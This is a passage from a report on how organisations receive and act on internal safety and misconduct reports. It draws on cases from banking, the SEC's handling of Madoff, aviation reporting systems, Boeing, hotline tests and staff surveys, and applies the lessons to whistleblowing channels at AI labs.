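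The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also missed the pattern. According to its 2017 review, an examiner asked Tolstedt in January 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning abuse of the incentive scheme. She said there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The review found no evidence that examiners then looked for the root cause.

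Tolstedt's answer resembles what Welch and Stubben later found to be true of the average company, so their finding should be applied with care. Many complaints may well be a sign of trust when they concern many different things, but seven hundred complaints about one practice indicate a problem with that practice.

Some employees who used the ethics line also lost their jobs. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, told CNN that Wells Fargo dismissed him for lateness eight days after he reported the sales practices in 2013. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate a Los Angeles manager and pay him about $5.4 million. The manager had reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line before losing his job in 2010.

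### Danske Bank: a confirmed report without a full investigation

Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the accounts of foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading unit in the Baltic states, emailed senior staff in Copenhagen in December 2013 to say that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. He cited a British-registered customer that had filed false accounts, and sent further reports in early 2014.

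Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm that investigated for the bank, reported in September 2018 that headquarters had received a good deal of confirmation of Wilkinson's allegations. Internal auditors visited the branch within weeks and found that it did not know who was behind some of its customers. The bank then hired consultants to examine the branch's controls, but did not properly investigate what Wilkinson had alleged about customers and staff. Wilkinson left in 2014, and the bank did not finish closing the foreign accounts until early 2016.

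In this case the channel worked until headquarters had to decide what to do. Wilkinson knew where to report, his email reached people outside the branch he was accusing, and auditors supported much of what he had written. But headquarters treated the matter mainly as a problem of weak procedures, and did not settle what the branch had already done or who had helped. Danske's staff in Copenhagen also could not easily find out for themselves, because the branch used a separate computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian.

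A lab could make the same mistake with the engineer's report. Its managers might confirm that the run had stopped early and write a better procedure for the next test, without finding out whether the model they were about to release was dangerous.

### Madoff: a recipient without the expertise

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. It collapsed in December 2008, when his clients believed they had about $65 billion with him. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, had worked out years earlier that Madoff's steady returns were practically impossible, and he first went to the SEC in May 2000. "Five times I reported my concerns, and no one would listen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*.

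The SEC's inspector general reported on the failure in August 2009. The agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. It had full legal power to demand his records, but the inspector general found that the staff were mostly inexperienced and did not understand the complaints well enough to test them. When they caught Madoff in contradictions, they accepted his explanations. At one point, two SEC offices were examining him without knowing about each other until Madoff told them.

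One simple check with the central depository that records US shareholdings would probably have been enough to expose Madoff's fraud, because it could have told the SEC that he didn't hold the large amounts of shares he claimed. When investigators asked for his account number there in 2006, he expected them to call the depository and assumed that he was finished, but they never called.

Staff also took Markopolos less seriously because he was neither an employee of Madoff nor an investor with him. That was a poor reason, since anyone with the right training could check his argument. The SEC has since become more open to outsiders, who made up about 38% of the people it rewarded in 2024.

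The Madoff case is the clearest evidence that an external recipient can fail as badly as an internal one. A generalist would find a report about an AI model's capabilities at least as hard to assess as one about options trading, and fewer people could explain it to them.

### Barclays and the named director

In June 2016 Barclays, a large British bank, received anonymous letters criticising a recently hired senior banker and the way the bank had hired him. Jes Staley, the chief executive, had worked with the man before and considered the letters an unfair personal attack. He asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written them. Colleagues told him that this was inappropriate, but he later tried again, apparently believing that he now had clearance. The security team got help from a US law enforcement agency but failed to identify the author.

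The board learned about this in early 2017, after an employee raised a concern. In May 2018 Britain's two financial regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he had lacked integrity, and he kept his job. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million later that year.

Staley had a personal interest in the complaint, so he should have had no part in handling it. The case also shows that a promise of anonymity gives little protection if a powerful person can order a search for the person who complained. Barclays needed someone who could tell its chief executive to stop, and whom the security team would obey.

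Since March 2016, British regulators have required larger banks and insurers to make one named director responsible for overseeing whistleblowing, and they expect that director to be a non-executive. This "whistleblowers' champion" must oversee the independence and effectiveness of the firm's arrangements, including the protection of people who report, and present a report to the board at least once a year. The director doesn't handle individual cases. The firm must also tell the regulator if it loses an employment tribunal case brought by a whistleblower.

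The rule was in force when Staley began his search but did not prevent it. It may still help, because a regulator can ask a named director what he or she did, while directors can easily avoid responsibility that the whole board shares. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to a large lab's officers and directors but doesn't make any one of them responsible for the channel.

### The case for going outside first

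Some whistleblower lawyers conclude from cases like these that employees should avoid internal channels. AIWI reports that the National Whistleblower Center generally advises this, especially when a company's lawyers handle the reports. The Center correctly warns that those lawyers serve the company. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report secret, which could deprive an employee of evidence in a retaliation case. The *Digital Realty* ruling also gives employees a legal reason to tell the SEC early.

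The best-known statistic on this side is the one from Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and his colleagues, that over 90% of retaliation cases involve internal reporters. How much riskier that makes the internal route depends on how many people take it:

- If 75% of reporters go inside first, as among the SEC's rewarded insiders in 2021, then a 90% share of retaliation cases would make internal reporting three times as risky per person.
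- If 90% go inside first, the risks are equal.
- If 98% do, internal reporting is less than a fifth as risky.

Among people who report misconduct, the share who do so internally is probably high. The companies in Welch and Stubben's data received 2 million internal reports. The insiders who won SEC awards are a poor guide to this share because all of them eventually reported outside their companies. But many of the internal reports concerned matters that no manager would retaliate over. The share among people who accuse their superiors of something serious is unknown, so Kohn's figure doesn't show whether internal or external reporting is safer for them.

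Companies whose internal hotlines received more reports later had less legal trouble, which is consistent with managers acting on those reports. The SEC also encourages whistleblowers to report internally first and may increase their award if they do. But neither point helps an employee whose company is likely to bury her report, and she can't tell from an average over 1,000 companies whether hers is one that would.

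The internal route is much faster for the engineer with six days until a launch, because a colleague can open the logs that afternoon. An outside agency would first have to find someone who understood the logs, and might take months. She loses that advantage if her report goes to the head of testing or anyone else who is responsible for the launch date. AIWI sensibly advises seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, but that also takes up some of the six days.

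## Aviation: which reports led to action and which were ignored

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing the warning to pilots at other airlines.

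Airlines and regulators built several incident reporting systems after this crash, and one has published figures on how recipients responded to its warnings.

### How NASA's system works

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, collected the reports itself, pilots would be reporting their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency expected to get more information if NASA received the reports instead. The ASRS analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

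Anyone can report an incident or a hazard. The top of the form, called the ID strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and sort it by type and urgency.
2. They put it together with any other reports of the same event.
3. If it describes a hazard that somebody should fix, they send an alert, without identifying details, to the organisation that can fix it.
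4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, sends the ID strip back to the reporter and destroys the original. Selected reports go into a public database.

The system is therefore confidential for the first few weeks and anonymous afterwards. Analysts can ask the reporter questions while they still have the strip. After they return it, NASA no longer has a name that it could be forced to reveal. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

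The returned strip also proves that the person filed a report, which matters if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The agency may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have filed the report within 10 days.

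NASA sends reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. Investigators will already be looking into an accident, and few people would defend immunity for a crime. But reporters have to know which category their report belongs in before they file it. Connell (2017), who directed the system at the time, writes in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that it is not a "whistleblowing reporting system", so a mechanic who thinks a manager is falsifying maintenance records needs a different channel.

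### How many reports lead to a change

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts from these reports, or about one for every 280. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

Many alerts concern small, concrete problems. Airport facilities and their maintenance were the most common subject in the ten years to 2023. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marks pavement pilots might mistake for a usable taxiway. After another, an FAA office said it would correct a discrepancy in how two charts showed the same holding pattern.

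ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything, so the result depends on who receives its alerts. Between 2007 and 2016 it sent 2,100 alerts and got 887 responses (about 42%). Connell breaks down those responses.

| What the recipient said | Share of the 887 responses |
|---|---|
| It had acted because of the alert | 21% |
| It had started to act because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| It had started to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
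| It accepted the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| It was still investigating | 4% |
| It accepted the facts but could not fix the problem | 3% |
| It disputed the facts | 21% |
| The alert contained too little information | 13% |
| The matter was outside its responsibility, or needed no response | 4% |

NASA counts the first six rows, 62% of the responses, as positive. That is generous, because they include organisations that saw no problem or could not solve it. Only the first two rows, about 290 cases or 14% of all the alerts, describe action that the alert caused. NASA received roughly 691,000 reports in those ten years, which works out to one known repair, finished or under way, for about every 2,400 reports. The true rate is probably higher, since some organisations that never replied may still have fixed the problem.

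*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell and Doyle, 2013) gives an earlier breakdown, for 1999 to 2012, with similar results. In 27% of responses, recipients said they had acted because of the alert, and in 19% they disputed the facts. The disputes may arise partly because NASA does not verify reports. Removing identifying details protects reporters, but it probably also makes their claims harder for an airport or a manufacturer to check.

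Besides alerts, the system produces data that NASA says contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight. Researchers can also look for patterns in the public database. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The number of reports has also grown faster than the funding to handle them. In an undated InvestigateWest article, Connell said that funding had been flat since 1997 and that her staff read every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

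### Why the counts cannot give accident rates

The 10,000 reports that ASRS receives each month are not a measure of how dangerous flying is. The FAA warns against using ASRS data to identify trends or to compare how common different problems are. Most of the reports are not investigated, many events go unreported, and some groups have more reason to report than others.

The February 2026 figures illustrate the last problem. Airline and private pilots sent 6,113 reports that month, and mechanics sent 260. According to FAA figures from 2012, there were about twice as many certified pilots as mechanics, so pilots were reporting roughly 12 times as often per person. Pilots may have more to gain from the penalty waiver or be more used to the form, so the gap doesn't show that they make 12 times as many dangerous mistakes.

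The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an airline has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 30% of them, which gives 60 reports. The next year it receives 120. It may have had 400 near misses with staff still reporting 30%, or 200 with staff reporting 60%. It may also have had 150 with staff reporting 80%, in which case reports doubled even though near misses fell.

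People who run these systems tend to choose the reassuring explanation. In 2023 NASA called a surge in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, which gave the increase since 2020 as 52%. Most of the surge probably happened because people were flying again after the pandemic. Airlines cancelled much of their schedule in 2020, and reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656. The final total for 2023 was 106,087, slightly below the 2019 level.

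By contrast, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treated a fall in reports from member companies as an encouraging sign that their safety measures were working, although the foundation said it would watch for "reporting fatigue". Either interpretation could be right, but an organisation that treats both a rise and a fall as good news can't learn much from the number of reports.

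### Joint review at the airlines

Airlines also run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), which are closer to something a lab could build. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a three-member committee reviews each report. One member represents management, one represents employees (usually through their union), and one is an FAA inspector. They must reach a decision that all three can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

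The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations and of anything that appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who filed it, though that person may have to complete extra training.

The rules differ for a report that is the only source of a finding. If a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and nobody else notices, the FAA learns of it only from the pilot's report. Punishing that pilot would discourage others from reporting, and the FAA would lose information it can't get any other way. The committee can therefore accept such a "sole-source" report however late it arrives. If a controller also recorded the deviation, the FAA can investigate using the controller's evidence and the airline can discipline the pilot based on what it learned independently, but generally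 neither may use the report itself.

When the committee finds a fault in the company's procedures, it recommends a fix to the head of the department concerned. The company can refuse, but the reason has to go in the programme's database. The committee also checks every year whether earlier fixes worked and whether a later change in procedures or training has undone them.

#### What the auditors found

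An earlier version of the programme looked considerably worse when government auditors examined it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) found that the FAA was not analysing the reports nationally, partly because the airlines kept them on their own computers. Staff at one airline filed 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements and omitted the subjects of the other reports. At another airline, missed checklist items were the most serious concern in early 2006 and were still appearing two quarters later. Inspectors reported these repeated problems to headquarters without asking why the airline's fixes had failed.

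The audit arose from the death of a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006, while he was looking for an oil leak on a running engine. The committee accepted the two pilots' report into the programme. An FAA inspector complained that the pilots should have been excluded because they had intentionally disregarded safety. The committee disagreed, and the guidance did not define intentional disregard for safety. The FAA's representative was on the committee to make its review independent, but he had once flown for the same airline. He gave the airline a copy of the inspector's confidential complaint, which exposed the inspector.

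Staff and management also disagreed about what the programme promised. In the FAA's reviews, half of respondents in 2005 said people saw it as an amnesty, compared with 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007 (the samples were small). Some pilots considered even extra training a punishment. Pilots at Delta withdrew from the programme for about two years, and those at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair also left over how the airlines treated people who filed reports.

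The FAA accepted nearly all of the auditors' recommendations, and in 2015 it stopped sending warning letters to people whose reports the committee accepts. In 2012 the inspector general found a similar weakness in a separate programme for air traffic controllers, which was collecting plenty of data without using it effectively to improve safety. Claims Journal (2012) reported that a controllers' union official disputed this.

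### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that the danger had been on record for years.

Before the collision, several reporting systems held accounts of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport, according to the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Some involved planes approaching the same runway as the airliner in the collision. Pilots and controllers had described helicopters flying above the recommended altitude, and the difficulty of having one controller handle both helicopters and planes, as one was doing on the night of the collision.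 Flight-tracking data showed that between January 2018 and February 2025, a plane and a helicopter on one of two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, including 348 times within 500 feet.

FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce documents showing it had done any. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the routes and the available data and its failure to act on recommendations. Some of the warnings had come from the FAA's own local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

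Fear also played a part. The Washington Examiner reported that the board heard evidence that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". Managers can be expected to do this when a workplace is judged by how few reports it generates. But many reports were still filed, so better protection for the people filing them would probably not have been enough. As at Wells Fargo, nobody with the authority to change the underlying arrangement had connected the cases.

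The problem was easier to spot in hindsight, because the investigators knew which airport and runway to search for, while the FAA was receiving reports from all over the country. Still, anyone counting encounters should have noticed 348 within 500 feet on two routes. Homendy told FlightGlobal in March 2025 that the board's early figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

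### Europe's list of reportable events

American pilots can choose whether to report. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 has since November 2015 required aviation staff to report certain events, which the European Commission lists in a separate regulation. The duty covers pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and people who design or build aircraft, among others. The list includes:

- a bird strike;
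- an aircraft entering a runway without permission or sliding off one;
- fire, smoke or fumes on board;
- wrong data entered into navigation equipment, if it endangered the aircraft or could have done so;
- serious cracks or corrosion found during maintenance;
- parts that leave the factory with departures from the approved design that could make an aircraft unsafe.

Most entries on the list don't require the person reporting to decide whether anyone broke a rule. A mechanic who finds a serious crack, for example, only has to report the crack. This avoids much of the difficulty with California's SB 53, where an employee may have to estimate how many people a danger could kill. The engineer in the earlier example would have had an easier time if "a required safety test ended early" were on a list. Some entries still call for judgment, particularly those about what "could have" happened. Staff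 can also voluntarily report hazards that are not on the list.

Staff have 72 hours to report an event to their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the organisation's analysis identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the original report. The final results should normally follow within three months. The organisation must also regularly tell its staff about the resulting fixes.

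The regulation protects reporters through a principle it calls just culture. Under it, organisations do not punish staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not treat employees or contractors worse because of what a report contains, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. That makes it easier to report a colleague's mistake, since the colleague will usually be protected too. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and then write internal rules for applying the principle. Staff can complain to a national body if the organisation breaks those rules.

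The regulation makes two exceptions, for wilful misconduct and for a serious disregard of an obvious risk. The second is hard to apply, as the El Paso dispute suggests, because experienced people can disagree about whether an act was careless or reckless. The regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may take a harsher view than the employer.

### Boeing

The systems described so far deal mostly with slips and hazards in daily operations. The concerns at Boeing were more like those at AI labs. Engineers and managers thought a product was unsafe, or that the company was building it too fast, and they had to say so to people responsible for the schedule.

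Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one such sensor. When a congressional committee produced the email in 2019, a senior Boeing engineer answered, correctly, that it showed the company's staff raised questions openly, but the aircraft had gone into service with the weakness the email asked about.

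Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to say that exhausted workers and late parts were creating a safety risk. He recommended stopping the production line and later met the programme head, but the line kept running. He wrote to the chief executive after the first crash and to the board before the second. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and how Boeing and the FAA had assessed it, and also to maintenance and crew errors. They did not establish that factory conditions caused either crash, so Pierson may have been right about the factory, but acting on his warning might not have prevented the crashes.

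A third complaint went through a formal channel, but only after both crashes. In 2019, Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal ethics complaint saying that managers had years earlier rejected a system for detecting false sensor readings, because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require. Boeing already used a version of that system on the larger 787. It is uncertain whether it would have prevented the crashes.

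Boeing had evidence before the crashes that some of its staff were afraid to report. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to Boeing employees, who check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress published the figures in 2020.

#### What the expert panel found

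Boeing introduced a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. Congress ordered an independent review of the company's safety culture, and the FAA's expert panel published its report in February 2024. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

The panel found a disconnect at Boeing between what senior management said about safety and what other employees experienced. Boeing had several reporting channels, and staff were not sure which to use for which concern. Many preferred to tell their own manager. The managers who investigated safety concerns could also decide the reporter's pay, promotion and discipline, and the panel doubted that the system could ensure open communication without retaliation. Boeing's reorganisation of the unit that does certification work for the FAA had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but the panel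 thought a manager could still retaliate through salary decisions or furlough rankings.

Extra reporting channels can confuse employees, even though each was presumably meant to help. An employee who has to choose between an ethics line, a safety portal, a quality system and a manager may pick the wrong one, and the report may then reach someone who can't act on it.

#### A sixfold rise in reports

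On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel issued its report, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed the plug for a repair and refitted it without the four bolts that hold it in place.

Boeing then urged its staff to report problems. It said that Speak Up received over 500% more reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same period of 2023, and called this a sign of progress towards a culture without fear of retaliation. Whistleblower reports about Boeing to the FAA also rose, from 11 in all of 2023 to 126 in roughly the first five months of 2024, according to the agency.

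Boeing's factories probably didn't become six times worse in two months. Much of the increase probably came from staff reporting older problems, because the accident had shown that they mattered or because managers were finally asking. Boeing's explanation is therefore plausible for the Speak Up reports, but it fits the FAA's figures less well. If employees had come to trust the internal channel, one might expect fewer of them to go to the regulator, but the number who did rose even faster. Perhaps people became more willing to report everywhere, or many tried Speak Up first and were disappointed. To tell which, Boeing would need to find out how many of the people who went to the FAA had already reported internally and what had happened to their reports.

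Evidence of pressure on Boeing employees also emerged later. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate committee that managers had ignored his concerns about gaps in the fuselage of the 787, then moved him to another programme. Boeing rejected his safety claims about the aircraft and said its testing had found no such danger. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the January 2024 accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who did certification work to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA said the colleague had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

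### What carries over to AI labs

NASA's confidentiality depends partly on how many people could have written a report. After an analyst removes the names from a report about a missed altitude, any of hundreds of pilots could be its author, whereas only five people could have written the engineer's report.

The volume of reports also makes the analysis possible. Pilots have been reporting the same kinds of event for fifty years, so an analyst can recognise a familiar hazard and look up earlier cases. A lab might see enough interrupted tests or misconfigured permissions to learn from them in the same way, but it may see a model behave alarmingly only once and have no earlier cases to compare it with.

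People in aviation also mostly agree about what they are trying to prevent, such as a plane hitting a mountain. Lab staff often disagree about whether a capability is dangerous at all, or whether a delay would make the world safer, and a reporting form can't resolve those disagreements.

AI labs have no outside body like NASA, which takes confidential reports from every company and has no power to punish anyone. The EU's AI Office accepts reports, but it also enforces the law. The FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA to keep those two roles separate. Most labs also have no union representative or government inspector who could sit on a joint committee. If a lab appointed all three committee members itself, they might all depend on the same executives.

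Several smaller features would work at a company of any size. A lab could promise not to punish honest mistakes that it learned about only from the person who made them. It could record its reasons for refusing any recommended fix, and check after a year whether the fixes it made had lasted. It could also have people with technical experience read the reports, as NASA does. But the lab would have to move faster, because the engineer has only six days before the launch. NASA allows its analysts five working days for a first reading, and the European deadlines allow six days for a report to reach the authority.

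## Test calls and staff surveys

A lab can check its channel before anything goes wrong. It can submit an invented concern and see how the handlers respond, or survey staff on whether they know about the channel and would use it. Only a survey can reach people who have a concern but never report it.

### Invented concerns at 250 companies

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested corporate hotlines in 2017. *Paper Versus Practice* is the published account, and an earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method in full. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 of the larger US listed companies and wrote four concerns to send them:

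- A city councillor wants to use the company's car park for an event at his child's school, and the council makes zoning decisions that affect the company.
- A supervisor suggests holding back invoices until the next quarter to balance the budget.
- A photograph shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign.
- An employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons fears losing client work to colleagues who do.

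Compliance officers thought his first drafts were too precise and tidy to pass for real reports, so he made them more casual. He framed each concern as a request for guidance, because companies usually answer questions but rarely tell the person who reported a concern how the investigation ended.

Soltes had planned to make some of the reports by phone, but the operators wrote them down so differently that he used web forms instead, or email where there was no form. He called the phone lines only to check that someone would take a report.

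Of the 231 companies whose hotlines Soltes could test, 49 had at least one obstacle to reporting. The most common, at 20 companies, was a link that led only to the hotline supplier's general page. Suppliers told callers to ask their own company for the right address. Four email addresses bounced and two phone numbers no longer worked. One address meant for anonymous reports accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

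Only 16 of the 53 obstacles were of kinds that Soltes considered serious enough to effectively prevent reporting by the affected route, and a company with a dead web link might still have a working phone line. The results therefore don't mean that a fifth of companies couldn't receive a report.

Most companies answered once a concern got through. Companies closed or ignored 64 of the 638 concerns (10%) within the two weeks he allowed. The first reply took 4.7 days on average, which is reasonable for a question about invoices but would leave the engineer little more than a day before the launch.

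The answers were less reassuring. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. On the invoices, one company described the practice as "a form of financial fraud", while another saw nothing wrong as long as the accounts recorded the bills. Two companies referred the question to human resources. Replies signed by a named person had an 18% chance of treating the invoices as serious, compared with 4% for other replies. The companies' size, age and record explained little of the variation, so the answer may depend largely on who happens to read the report.

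### The limits of testing

Harvard's ethics board decided the study was not research on human subjects because Soltes contacted companies, not individuals. The university's lawyers were more worried, since lying to a company in a way that costs it money can be fraud. Soltes therefore asked mostly about hypothetical situations, used words such as "suppose", answered no follow-up questions and kept the companies' names secret. If a form required him to say who he was, he left "employee" selected but added that he did not want to give his position. This was still misleading, and compliance staff spent time on his questions.

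Soltes never replied to the companies, so he could not test their investigations. He quotes a manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost ADT over $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if the company had investigated the first call properly. A test that checked only whether ADT accepted reports could have missed these inadequate investigations.

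Soltes suggests that the FBI could test a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one. Outsiders would find an AI lab's SB 53 channel harder to test, because the lab may open it only to covered employees. Soltes couldn't test 19 of the companies in his study, some of which showed the contact details only to staff who had logged in.

A lab that tests its own channel, as Anthropic has promised to do, can itself authorise the deception involved. A board member could use the anonymous form to ask whether a team may release a model if a required test stopped at task 120 of 200. The board could then see whether the question reached someone who understood it, and whether anyone tried to find out who sent it. Inventing an accusation against a real employee would be unfair, and too many tests might lead handlers to dismiss a real report as another exercise.

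A few tests also give little information about how often a channel fails. If handlers ignore one report in ten at random, a lab that sends four test reports has a 66% chance of getting an answer to all of them. It would need to send 29 for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Tests are therefore better for finding broken links and confused handlers than for estimating how many reports go unanswered.

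### Five questions for staff

A useful survey follows a concern from the start:

1. Do you know how to report a concern?
2. Would you use the internal channel?
3. Have you seen a serious problem in the past year?
4. Did you report it, and to whom?
5. What happened next?

Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 employees answer a survey. Sixty have seen a serious problem, 30 of those reported it, and 12 of the 30 say they faced retaliation. The retaliation rate among people who reported is 40%, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to report, but the lab could also truthfully say that 2% of respondents suffered retaliation. With only 30 reporters, the margin of error puts the 40% rate anywhere between about 22% and 58%.

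The 400 people who didn't answer are a bigger problem. If 40 of them also saw something serious and none reported it, the true share who reported is 30%, not the survey's 50%. People who distrust the company are probably less likely to fill in its survey. Anyone who has resigned or lost their job over a report will be missing too, unless the lab surveys former staff.

The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, has asked American workers similar questions for many years. In its 2020 survey, 86% of those who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, up from 69% in 2017. Among those who reported, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 44% to 79%. Worse behaviour by managers probably doesn't explain all of that rise. The pandemic may have made workplaces more tense, and workers may have started to count more kinds of treatment as retaliation. The figures also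 include people who only told their supervisor, so they don't show how well hotlines work.

England's National Health Service measures two reasons for staying silent separately in its staff survey. In 2023, about 62% of staff said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about 50% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. So at least about 12% felt safe but weren't confident that speaking up would lead to action. Stronger protection from retaliation would do little to get them to speak up. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers, doubt that anyone would act deterred people about as often as fear did.

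Asking executives whether staff feel safe speaking up is a poor substitute for asking staff. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. Three in ten employees said they did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, but 90% of executives thought their staff were comfortable speaking up about AI.

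### What AI staff have said

The evidence from people who build AI is thinner. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. This suggests that many find it risky to object in front of colleagues. It doesn't show that they avoid internal channels, since someone who stays silent in a meeting may still file a report afterwards.

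Interviews suggest the same. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led a study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, said the engineers she interviewed knew and cared about ethical problems but worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asked more directly about reporting channels in interviews with current and former employees and contractors of the leading AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* concludes that a large share of them did not know of or understand their company's internal system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former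 insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing, which would give a nervous employee a reason to skip it.

AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or what it means by "a large share". It also campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so people with bad experiences may be more likely to talk to it. The interviews are good evidence that these fears exist at AI companies, but not of how common they are.

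A newer survey could give a better answer. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board approved it. It asks which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The core questions take about five minutes. AIWI has promised a report on the results.

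Confirming that anonymous respondents work at these labs is difficult. AIWI says its recruitment methods give a first indication of who does, but it doesn't describe them. It also asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to spot suspicious responses, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. AIWI probably means it doesn't collect anything that identifies a person, but a cautious employee might not read it that way.

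Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. That should reduce the temptation to make an employer look good, but it also means the results may not show whether any particular lab's channel works.

Labs may also resist outside surveys. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI founder Karl Koch said one AI company sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He did not name the company. A lab could survey its own staff more easily and reach nearly all of them, but staff would have more reason to worry about who could see their answers.

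### Hiding each answer in noise

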